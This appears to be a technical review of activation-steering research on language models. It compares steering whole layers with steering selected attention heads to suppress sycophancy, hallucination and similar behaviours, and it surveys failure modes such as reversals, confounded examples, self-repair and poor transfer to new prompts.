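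By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed the next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. In the 2025 version, removing this filter often made steering slightly more effective but increased the spillover. Steering only when the prompt met a condition often reduced the spillover, with little loss of effectiveness. Developers can therefore reduce spillover without changing where they intervene, and a fair test of steering heads against steering whole layers should use the same precautions for both.

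The 2025 version also found relatively small changes on the tests that earlier studies mostly used, such as TruthfulQA and reasoning tests. A developer who subtracts a hallucination vector and checks only these might conclude that nothing else has changed. A better check would include behaviours that users would notice, such as flattery.

Raj found smaller spillover with gentler steering. He added the vector for one behaviour at a fifth of the residual stream's average length and measured the effect on each of the six other behaviours, at seven depths in four models. The average change in the probability of the affected answer peaked at about 0.036, around 42 percent of the way through the model, and was between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. His chosen settings, which used various strengths, changed the intended behaviour by an average of 0.124. In three of the four models, the layers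 he had chosen for steering were between 35 and 52 percent of the way through, close to the peak. Steering at a layer that gives good control over one behaviour may also easily disturb others.

The angle between two behaviours' steering vectors is of limited use for predicting how steering one behaviour will affect the other. Raj found a correlation of 0.29 between the vectors' cosine similarity and the change in the other behaviour when he took the signs into account, and 0.04 for the size of the change alone. A developer therefore has to test the steered model to find out whether two behaviours are independent, even if their vectors are nearly at right angles.

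We have little direct evidence on whether steering heads instead of whole layers would reduce spillover. Izawa and colleagues found that the same three heads influence malice, sycophancy, humour and passion, so steering them against one could easily affect the others, though the researchers didn't measure this. In an experiment on tool use by He and colleagues, steering heads in Llama also seems to have suppressed necessary tool calls along with unnecessary ones. Researchers could compare the two approaches by running the tests from Siu and colleagues on both, at strengths that reduce sycophancy equally, and seeing which changes the other scores less.

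## When does whole-layer steering fail?

Steering a whole layer can leave the text coherent and still fail to suppress the behaviour. The vector may reduce the behaviour on some prompts and increase it on others, or it may represent something that merely accompanies the behaviour. Some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction, and even a vector that works may be less effective than a written instruction. The main studies of these failures steered the residual stream, not attention heads, so we mostly have to infer from how the interventions work whether steering heads would help.

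### The effect varies and can reverse

The average effect of a steering vector can hide many failures, as Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They computed difference-of-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 14B at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength they recorded

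m = logit of the answer showing the behaviour − logit of the other answer

where a logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts scores to probabilities. The slope of m against the steering strength is the question's steerability. If m rises from −1 at a strength of −1 to 1 at a strength of 1, the slope is 1. A negative slope means that subtracting the vector makes the behaviour more likely.

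In several of the 40 sets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. Suppose 60 questions out of 100 have a slope of 2 and the other 40 have a slope of −1. The average slope is 0.8, so steering appears to work, but subtracting the vector would increase the behaviour on 40 questions. Reversing the vector's sign wouldn't help, because subtracting it would then increase the behaviour on the other 60.

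Steerability depended more on the behaviour than on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two models. Vectors computed with plain prompts usually still worked when Tan and colleagues added an instruction for or against the behaviour, though less well on average. They transferred somewhat better when the instruction hardly changed the unsteered model's behaviour. This is a drawback for suppression, because developers most need the vector when something in the prompt makes the model more likely to misbehave.

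These models are now old, and later work on reversals has mostly reused one of them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B and found that steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 percent between behaviours. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would presumably shift about half of the questions each way, so a share near 50 percent suggests that the vector has no consistent effect. These figures include shifts too small to change the model's answer.

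Some prompts hardly respond to steering, and raising the strength enough to affect them can degrade the text. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering had little effect on about a quarter of the prompts at ordinary strengths. Almost all of them responded at a strength of 8, but the text often went off topic or became incoherent.

### Predicting which vectors will work

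A developer would like to know in advance whether a vector is reliable. Braun found two properties of the examples that help to predict this. One is how well the pairs agree. If dᵢ is the difference between the two activations in pair i, and v is the average of these differences, then

agreement = average of cos(dᵢ, v)

The other is how well v separates the two groups of examples, measured along v itself:

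d′ = (distance between the group means) / (typical spread within a group)

Behaviours with higher agreement or a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to contradict this. Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, they found a correlation of −0.045 between the separation of the examples and the success of steering. But the two results may both be right, because the methods differ. Bas and Novak didn't divide the separation by the spread, as d′ does. A behaviour with group means 10 apart and a spread of 20 has a d′ of 0.5, while one with means only 2 apart and a spread of 0.5 has a d′ of 4. Bas and Novak also scored free text instead of multiple-choice answers, and their paper describes the separation as a difference in activations in one place and a difference in trait scores in another.

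High agreement doesn't guarantee a good vector, however. Braun compared seven kinds of training prompt, some of which included an instruction for or against the behaviour. The instructions greatly increased agreement between pairs, yet no kind of prompt produced a clearly better steering vector than the others. This is probably because every pair then contained the same two instructions, which made the pairs' differences similar even if the behaviour itself didn't. Agreement may be useful for comparing behaviours, but a developer can't make a vector more reliable just by writing prompts that increase agreement.

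Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested a different predictor, the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to activations from earlier layers to see which token scores highest. For 24 concepts with two possible answers each, Billa measured how often the top-scoring token was correct and took the highest accuracy at any layer. In each of five models, this accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Across more varied tasks, the correlation was only 0.18. The method also needs single-token answers, which makes it hard to apply to flattery, since a model can flatter in many ways.

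It may be more practical to start steering and check early whether it is working. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers with three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, using 150 concepts and many steering strengths. Between 11 and 23 percent of the answers expressed the concept and still made sense, depending on the model and the kind of vector. The rates were low partly because some strengths were obviously too weak or too strong, but the range of strengths that worked also differed greatly between concepts.

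Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict, from up to the first six tokens, whether the steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. They ran both the steered and unsteered models on those tokens and compared the activations at several layers. With difference-of-means vectors, the classifier's macro-F1 score, which gives the three outcomes equal weight, was about 0.72 out of 1 on concepts it hadn't seen in training. A developer could use such a classifier to change the steering strength before the model has written much. But the experiment involved adding concepts, and the absence of flattery may be harder to predict from six tokens than the presence of a concept.

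Adding a fixed vector to each head wouldn't remove this variation, because the model would still receive the same change on every prompt. Scaling a head, or steering only when a probe detects the behaviour, might do better because the change then depends on the prompt. Conditional steering of a whole layer has the same advantage. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' haiku prompts were probably too easy to reveal reversals, since steering even randomly chosen heads could succeed on all of them.

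### The examples differ in more than the behaviour

A difference of means contains every average difference between the two groups of examples. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 2 in a flattering answer and 0 in a frank one, and the second is 4 in a long answer and 0 in a short one. A developer collects four flattering answers and four frank ones, but the flattering ones happen to be longer.

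| Group | Activations | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | (2, 4), (2, 4), (2, 4), (2, 0) | (2, 3) |
| Frank | (0, 4), (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

The steering vector is (2, 2), so it represents length as much as flattery. Subtracting it from a long flattering answer, (2, 4), gives (0, 2), which removes the flattery but also shortens the answer. This could even backfire if the model normally disagrees by explaining its reasons at length, because shorter answers may leave out the disagreement.

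Collecting more examples in the same proportions would give the same vector, so the developer needs to balance the groups instead. With two long and two short answers in each group, the means would be (2, 2) and (0, 2), and the vector would be (2, 0).

The same bias would affect the choice of heads. Suppose head A writes the first number and head B writes the second. Their contributions to the vector are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and both have a dot product of 4 with (2, 2), so Izawa and colleagues' ranking would rate the length head as highly as the flattery head. Patching could produce the same error, because a head that controls length also changes the relative probability of a long flattering answer and a short critical one. A developer who steers heads can notice the problem by steering each one separately and checking what changes, but only if they think to check length.

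Balancing the examples doesn't always stop the answer letter from affecting steering. Tan and colleagues made each letter equally common among the answers that showed the behaviour and those that didn't, so averaging removed the letter from the steering vector as far as possible. Some behaviours were still much easier to steer when the target answer was A, and others when it was B.

Steering vectors also seem to represent more than the behaviours they are named after. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* compares vectors on seven datasets by the share of prompts each vector moved in the right direction. On six of them, the best vector came from a different dataset, and in one of those cases it had a cosine similarity of −0.42 with the dataset's own vector. With several vectors to choose from, another dataset's vector will sometimes do best by chance, but these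 results are still hard to explain if each vector isolates its own behaviour.

Whole-layer steering can also fail depending on which tokens a developer records activations from. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, a program walks across a grid by one of two routes. At the fork, its activations are the same whichever route it then takes, so the difference between the two routes' activations is zero. Averaging over the whole walk gives a nonzero vector, but it represents the squares the program visits after choosing. Adding this vector only changed the probability of the upper route from 0.43 to 0.41. A vector computed from the gradient of the choice itself raised the probability to 0.82.

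If a developer builds a steering vector from a flattering and a frank answer to the same prompt, the activations at the end of the prompt are identical, so their difference is zero. Activations recorded during the answers can still be useful, because each token the model writes affects the next ones. But averaging over them may capture the tone of an answer that has already agreed more than whatever made the model agree. Recording attention-head outputs at the same tokens would have the same drawback.

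### Behaviours that one direction doesn't capture

Even well-balanced examples can produce a poor vector if the behaviour takes several forms. Suppose praising a bad poem adds (3, 0) to an activation, while giving way on a fact adds (0, 3). With equal numbers of each, the difference of means is (1.5, 1.5). Subtracting this from the praise example gives (1.5, −1.5), so half of the praise remains and the second number has an unusual value. If the two forms added (3, 0) and (−3, 0), the difference of means would be zero, leaving nothing to subtract.

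Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour. The low agreement between pairs for hard-to-steer behaviours fits this, but noisy or badly written examples would also lower agreement. Braun also trained linear classifiers on the activations, and they separated the two groups almost perfectly even for hard-to-steer behaviours. This doesn't show that a good direction exists, because Braun measured the separation on the same activations used to train the classifiers. Each classifier had 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, and a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups when each activation has more numbers than there are activations.

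Some kinds of behaviour respond better to steering than others. Bas and Novak tried to make Llama 3.1 8B show each of 50 behaviours, either by adding a difference-of-means vector at layer 15 or by describing the character in the prompt. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
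| Characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge. A Marie Curie vector might make the model sound like a scientist without making it recall her life. On formatting rules, steering produced double spacing well but was often worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

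When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, characters and formats peaked highest, and personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked lower. This ranking isn't very secure, because they steered at only one layer and average coherence fell to 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting.

Sycophancy and hallucination were among the behaviours that steering increased most compared with prompting, with an advantage of more than 60 points for hallucination. This is limited evidence for suppression, because a judge may count muddled text as hallucination, and a behaviour that is easy to add can still be hard to remove. Raj, for example, found that fabrication in free text rose slightly whether he added or subtracted the steering vector. This may be partly because steering could make a model more willing to admit ignorance but can't give it the facts it lacks.

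*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues that some interference between behaviours is unavoidable. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions that are all at right angles, so if a model represents more than d concepts, some of them must overlap. The overlap may be tiny, however, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles. A single head has only about 128 dimensions, so overlap could be worse there, unless the head also represents far fewer concepts.

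Adding fixed vectors to several heads in a layer wouldn't solve the problem of flattery taking two forms, because both forms would still receive the same change. Zeroing heads could work if one head wrote (3, 0) only when the model praised a poem and another wrote (0, 3) only when it gave in to the user on a fact. This would remove whichever form was present and leave frank answers unchanged. Real heads are probably not so specialised, because Izawa and colleagues found the same three heads behind malice, humour and sycophancy.

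### Compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A steering vector can work as intended and still be the wrong choice. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The model had to work a concept into its answers to ordinary requests. A judge model gave each answer a combined score from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. For each steering method and concept, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the requests and tested it on the other half.

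| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained change to activations) | 0.741 |
| LoRA (trained change to weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Probe direction | 0.098 |

Prompting scored nearly four times as high as the difference of means. The probe had the lowest score in the table, although it was one of the best methods at detecting concepts in text. Prompting's lead over the trained steering vector was larger in the 9-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one.

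The benchmark classes LoReFT as fine-tuning, but LoReFT leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies a small trained transformation to the activations. The results therefore show that training the change works much better than averaging examples, not that changing activations is a bad idea. LoReFT's change also depends on the current activation, so it isn't limited to one fixed vector.

The difference of means may also have been at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept, while the Gemma model wrote those without it, in response to a different mix of requests. The vector could therefore have included differences in writing style and subject as well as the concept. The benchmark takes its concepts from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, and *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises it for using these instead of explicit definitions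 of behaviours. The benchmark also tests adding a topic to an answer, which is quite different from suppressing flattery.

Later work has narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. Wu and colleagues attributed part of the gap to training that only made text with the concept more likely. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, they trained with pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept and one without. They trained the vector to make the answer with the concept more likely relative to the ordinary one when the vector is added, and to do the reverse when its direction is removed from the activations. The vector is therefore trained to suppress the concept as well as to produce it. They report that this substantially reduced prompting's lead on models of up to 27 billion parameters. For suppression, a plain instruction still did better unless the user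 tried to override it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled data to choose and describe the autoencoders' features, the features scored close to LoRA. This was a large improvement, but LoRA itself scored well below prompting. Writing new descriptions may also make the task easier than a developer's, which is to find a feature for a given behaviour.

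AxBench didn't test attention heads, but applying a poor vector to a few heads instead of a whole layer probably wouldn't close a gap this large. Training the vectors would probably help more, as it did when Yin and colleagues steered heads. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, steering heads reduced sycophancy on TruthfulQA more than a system prompt did. However, the researchers tried only one fairly short prompt, and a better one might have worked as well as steering.

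## When does head-level localisation fail?

Finding the heads behind a behaviour is worthwhile only if changing them works better than changing something else. Sometimes it doesn't, because changing parts of the model that have little to do with the behaviour can also suppress it. In other cases, later components offset part of the change, the MLP blocks produce much of the behaviour, or the chosen heads have little effect on new prompts.

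### Locating a fact and editing it

The best-known evidence against localisation concerns facts and MLP layers, not behaviours and heads. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact, they looked for the layers that carry it with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Space Needle", copied the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers back in, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered:

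tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p original − p noisy)

For the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.5, their tracing effect would be 0.499 / 0.922, or about 0.54.

The researchers then used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They edited each fact at nine different layers and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved. Edits generally worked no better where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only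 to 94.8 percent.

These percentages can mislead, because ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last. Most of the 94.7 percent probably reflects the failure at that one layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But this also weakens the case for localisation, because a developer doesn't need to know where a fact is stored if an edit works at almost any layer.

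Hase and colleagues also tried to make editing resemble tracing as closely as possible, by having the edit recover the true answer from the noisy input. Tracing results then predicted editing success to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

The ROME results may not apply to flattery, because ROME optimises its edit for each fact and so may be able to override whatever the other layers contribute. A difference of means isn't optimised in this way, so the choice of location may matter more. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared their causal rankings of heads with probes and with random choice. At least one causal ranking was significantly better in 94 percent of the comparisons when steering added a difference of means, in 78 percent when it overwrote the heads' outputs, and in 44 percent when it used a trained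 transformation. Yin and colleagues also got good results from trained offsets in random heads. Localisation therefore probably helps most with simple, untrained interventions.

### Steering every head at once

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also tested whether they needed to select heads. They added an unscaled steering vector to every head, which amounts to steering the whole attention output at every layer, and compared the results with stronger steering of the selected heads.

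On some models and tasks, steering every head worked about as well as steering the best selection of heads, both on the prompts used to compute the vectors and on new ones. Sycophancy was particularly easy to change on the original haiku prompts, where steering even a random 3 percent of the heads was enough.

Steering only selected heads didn't clearly reduce side effects either. Steering every head sometimes made responses less fluent or less relevant. But contrary to the usual argument for localisation, the rankings that found the smallest effective sets of heads tended to cause the largest losses on MMLU, while steering every head at a strength of 1 caused very little loss.

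The likely reason is that steering only a few heads requires much greater strength. When the steering vector was a difference of means, the best settings for steering 1 to 9 percent of the heads used strengths between 6 and 10. Suppose a head's average output along some direction is 1 in flattering answers and −1 in frank ones. A strength of 1 subtracts the difference of 2, which moves a flattering output from 1 to −1, a normal value for a frank answer. A strength of 8 subtracts 16 and moves it to −15, which later layers have probably never received in training. However, Izawa and colleagues found that steering three heads to suppress traits preserved MMLU scores better than steering whole layers, so the damage may depend on the task and on which heads the developer picks.

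Sankaranarayanan and colleagues still expect localisation to be useful for more ambitious goals. In each of their tasks, a single binary variable, such as whether the user likes the poem, determines the response. A developer might want to control several behaviours at once, or to make a finer distinction, such as reducing flattery without making the model cold. They suggest that steering whole layers may be best for concepts the model represents broadly, while concepts that are weakly represented or have several interacting parts may require steering selected heads.

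This is plausible, but they didn't test it. It would also require different heads for different behaviours, whereas the same Style Modulation Heads affect several traits.

### When other components compensate

Removing a head can change the output by less than the head contributed, because later components compensate for its absence. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes it for whole attention layers in a model recalling facts. Knocking out one attention layer caused another to increase its effect.

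*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the same thing for single heads. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to a token's logit without passing through later components. The researchers replaced the head's output with its output on other text, then compared the actual fall in the logit with the fall they would expect from losing the direct effect:

self-repair = expected fall − actual fall

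If a head directly adds 2 to a logit but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5, which is called self-repair. Many heads in the later layers of the models studied showed self-repair on the tokens where their direct effect was largest. The repair was imperfect and usually left a small but noticeable change in the logit.

Part of the effect may come from layer normalisation. Removing a head's output can reduce the norm of the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains. Another part comes from neurons in late MLP blocks that normally counteract the head's output and do so less when the head is removed.

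Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this standing opposition is the main explanation. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers then varied the core's signal gradually instead of removing it. At a dose λ of 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is halfway between its values for the true and the false version of the statement, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite version. They found that the contribution of a later component to the verdict roughly follows a straight line:

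contribution = b + γλ

Suppose b is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. The component contributes −1 when the core is intact, 0.5 at a dose of 0, and 2 at a dose of −1. It responds to the core at the same rate throughout, but someone who compared only the intact and fully altered models might conclude that a backup had switched on. A true backup would stay at its resting level until the core's signal became weak enough, and then start to contribute.

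Of the 81 components the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these had a negative slope, which means they counteract the core. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between fairly well. In GPT-2 Small, a much older model, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed a line, all with negative slopes. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation the researchers checked.

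The proportions may not hold for components in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 for promoting or suppressing words related to truth and falsity. A true-or-false verdict is also far simpler than a flattering critique. But if the compensation for flattery is similar, it affects steering as well as removal. Let a head contribute 4λ to flattery and let a later component contribute 0.5 − 1.5λ. The total is

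4λ + 0.5 − 1.5λ = 0.5 + 2.5λ

Reducing the dose from 1 to 0 removes the head's own contribution of 4 units, but the total falls by only 2.5. Steering the head to a dose of −0.6 lowers the total by the full 4, which setting the head's output to zero can't do, though stronger steering also risks more side effects. Steering can offset only a limited amount of compensation, because in these experiments the responses levelled off beyond a dose of −1.

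Self-repair also makes it harder to find the right heads. If later components compensate when a head is knocked out, the head looks less important than it is. This may be one reason why knockouts were a poor way to choose heads in Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' comparison. Patching can also understate what a head contributes by itself, for the same reason. This matters less when patching is used to choose heads for steering, since much the same compensation will occur when the developer steers the head.

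These failures don't make whole-layer steering clearly better, because later components can compensate for a steered layer just as they can for a steered head. *The Hydra Effect* concerns the loss of an entire attention layer. Overwriting enough heads can also suppress a behaviour despite compensation. Chen, Huang and colleagues stopped most of Llama 2 13B's needless apologies this way.

### Behaviours in the MLP blocks

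A search that ranks only attention heads can't select an MLP block, even if that block produces most of the unwanted behaviour. This matters especially when training has put the behaviour into the MLP blocks. An informal experiment from August 2026 tested such a case, using a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained to give bad medical advice with an adapter that changed only the MLP blocks.

The researcher divided the model into 784 heads and 224 slices of MLP blocks. For a given question, the experiment copied the output of one of these units from the original model into the badly trained one and measured how far the answer shifted towards safety. A search then combined the most useful units, rejecting any that moved the scores on a science test too far. It chose 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP slices at all. An AI judge rated the answers to 36 new questions without knowing which method had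 produced them:

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Badly trained model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Outputs of 17 heads copied | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |

Patching only the attention heads undid nearly all the damage, even though training had changed only the MLP blocks. The altered blocks may affect the answer mainly through what later heads read from the residual stream. Whatever the reason, where training changed a model may be a poor guide to where an intervention will work. The units that the adapter had changed most were not the ones that affected behaviour most (rank correlation −0.17).

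The table isn't a fair comparison of heads and layers, because copying supplies new activations from a safe model for each question, whereas removing a direction makes the same kind of change every time. Copying also requires running both models, which makes sense only if the developer needs something else that the fine-tuning added. The experiment is small, and its search settings didn't carry over directly to a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. In that model, the number of safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30 only after the researcher loosened the science-test limit.

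MLP blocks mattered more for the ordinary sycophancy of a chat model. The same researcher damaged one sub-layer at a time by storing its weights very coarsely. Damaging the MLP block in layer 18 reduced sycophancy by 53 points and accuracy on science questions by 25, a difference of 28. The largest difference for an attention sub-layer was 25. A search for units to set to zero then selected nine heads and three MLP slices. Zeroing them all lowered sycophancy from 97 to 78 percent and accuracy on the science questions from 98 to 95 percent. A search limited to heads would have missed the three slices, and most of the sycophancy remained even with the mixed set.

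The search also shows that a high-scoring head can be the wrong one to target. The three highest-scoring units were all heads in layer 0. With any one of them removed, the model still passed the science check, but its agreeableness fell from 99 percent to between 51 and 82 percent. Testing only general knowledge would not have revealed this drop.

These results give mixed support to the argument that localisation will help with combined goals. The units behind sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness barely overlapped, and removing the units for one trait left the other two almost unchanged. This is encouraging, and differs from what Izawa and colleagues found for the Style Modulation Heads. But when the researcher removed a combined set of 17 units to weaken all three traits, the model chose answers typical of psychopathy 35 percent of the time, up from 9 percent. The study tested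 one model with 150 two-choice questions per trait, so this is only a warning that removing several traits together can have effects that don't appear when a developer removes them separately.

### New prompts and larger models

A set of heads may work well only on prompts like those used to find it. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues took the best heads from their original tasks and steered them on other datasets, using 300 samples per task. The ranges below cover their three models:

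| Aim | Original prompts | New prompts | Success on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce sycophancy | Critique a haiku | An expert states an opinion | 10–30% |
| Refuse harmless requests | Short instructions | General requests | 40–80% |
| Answer in verse | Open questions | Creative-writing prompts | 20–80% |

The drop is most striking for sycophancy, because the best settings had succeeded on every haiku prompt in all three models. One explanation is that the two datasets test different behaviours. The heads that carry information on how the user feels about a poem may not be the ones that make the model defer to an expert.

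The scoring may also have exaggerated the drop. For sycophancy, the judge decides whether the steered response points out more flaws or offers more suggestions than the unsteered one. This test suits critiques of poems, but a response can disagree with an expert without listing flaws. If the researchers used the same test for the new prompts, as they seem to have done, the judge may have counted some less sycophantic responses as failures.

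It is also unclear whether the heads or the steering vectors failed to transfer. A researcher could test this by keeping the old heads and computing new vectors from the new dataset. If the success rate recovered, the heads would be general and only the vectors would be specific to the haiku prompts. If it didn't, the researcher would have to find new heads for each form of sycophancy, which would make the method much less practical. Whole-layer vectors can also transfer poorly, so the low success rates alone aren't a reason to prefer layers.

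Head-level localisation may also be harder in larger models. Izawa and colleagues found style heads in several layers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B-A3B, whereas those in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were mainly in one layer. Steering the attention output strongly affected traits at six layers in Gemma and at layers 27, 32 and 39 in Qwen3, and each of these layers might have its own important heads. In both models, contribution scores were only a partial guide to which heads affected the traits. In layer 24 of Gemma, for example, heads 7 and 8 clearly contributed to the trait direction, but steering head 2 also strengthened the traits.

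Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models can distribute a function more widely because they have more capacity. However, both models differ from the smaller ones in design as well as size. Gemma 3 has extra normalisation steps and mixes two kinds of attention, while Qwen3 30B-A3B uses a mixture of experts, so only some of its MLP parameters process each token. To separate the effects of size and design, someone would have to repeat the analysis on small and large models of the same family.

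A trait's spread across layers may hinder removing it more than adding it. Steering heads in a single layer of Gemma was enough to bring a trait to its maximum. But if six layers can each produce the trait, zeroing the heads in one may leave the other five still producing it. The developer would then have to intervene in many more places and would lose the simplicity of a three-head method.

The 67-billion-parameter test of LocUS doesn't settle whether behaviours are more spread out in larger models. Tallini and colleagues selected about 3 percent of that model's heads, compared with 3 to 5 percent in the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The similar percentages may reflect LocUS's cut-off, two standard deviations above the average score, which tends to select a small percentage of heads whatever the size of the model. If the scores were normally distributed, it would always select about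 2.3 percent.

### Behaviours without telltale words

LocUS is limited to behaviours that show in the vocabulary, and even some toxicity does not. A polite but cruel remark such as "I'm sure that was your best effort" would be hard to catch because every word in it is harmless.

Sycophancy about facts is even harder to localise. Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model agrees instead of answering "Canberra". The next question might be about chemistry, with a different pair of right and wrong answers. Over hundreds of questions, hardly any of these words recur often enough to enter the list. A word that makes up 0.002 percent of the sycophantic answers and 0.001 percent of the honest ones has a relevance of 0.00002 × log 2, or about 0.000014. Words from stock phrases, such as "right" and "apologise", are much more frequent and would score higher. LocUS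 might therefore select heads that help phrase the concession and miss the ones that carry the user's false claim to the answer.

Steering those heads could make the model stop apologising but still give the wrong answer. A judge that looks for a flattering manner might record this as an improvement, whereas a test of factual accuracy would not. Tallini and colleagues used a judge of this kind to test for sycophancy, so their results don't show how well LocUS would do on a test of accuracy.

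The failure on sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B may have a different cause. LocUS raised perplexity from 9.4 to 11.4 without reducing sycophancy, but no other method, including whole-layer steering, lowered the sycophancy score by even one point in that model, so the steering vectors may have been poor. Steering the same heads with vectors trained directly to reduce sycophancy would help test this. If sycophancy then fell, that would suggest the word list had found suitable heads.

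Editing the word list by hand doesn't help when no list of words distinguishes the behaviour, as with much fabrication. A developer would then have to rank heads by their effect on the whole response, for example by patching, and would still need examples in which the model's behaviour clearly differs.
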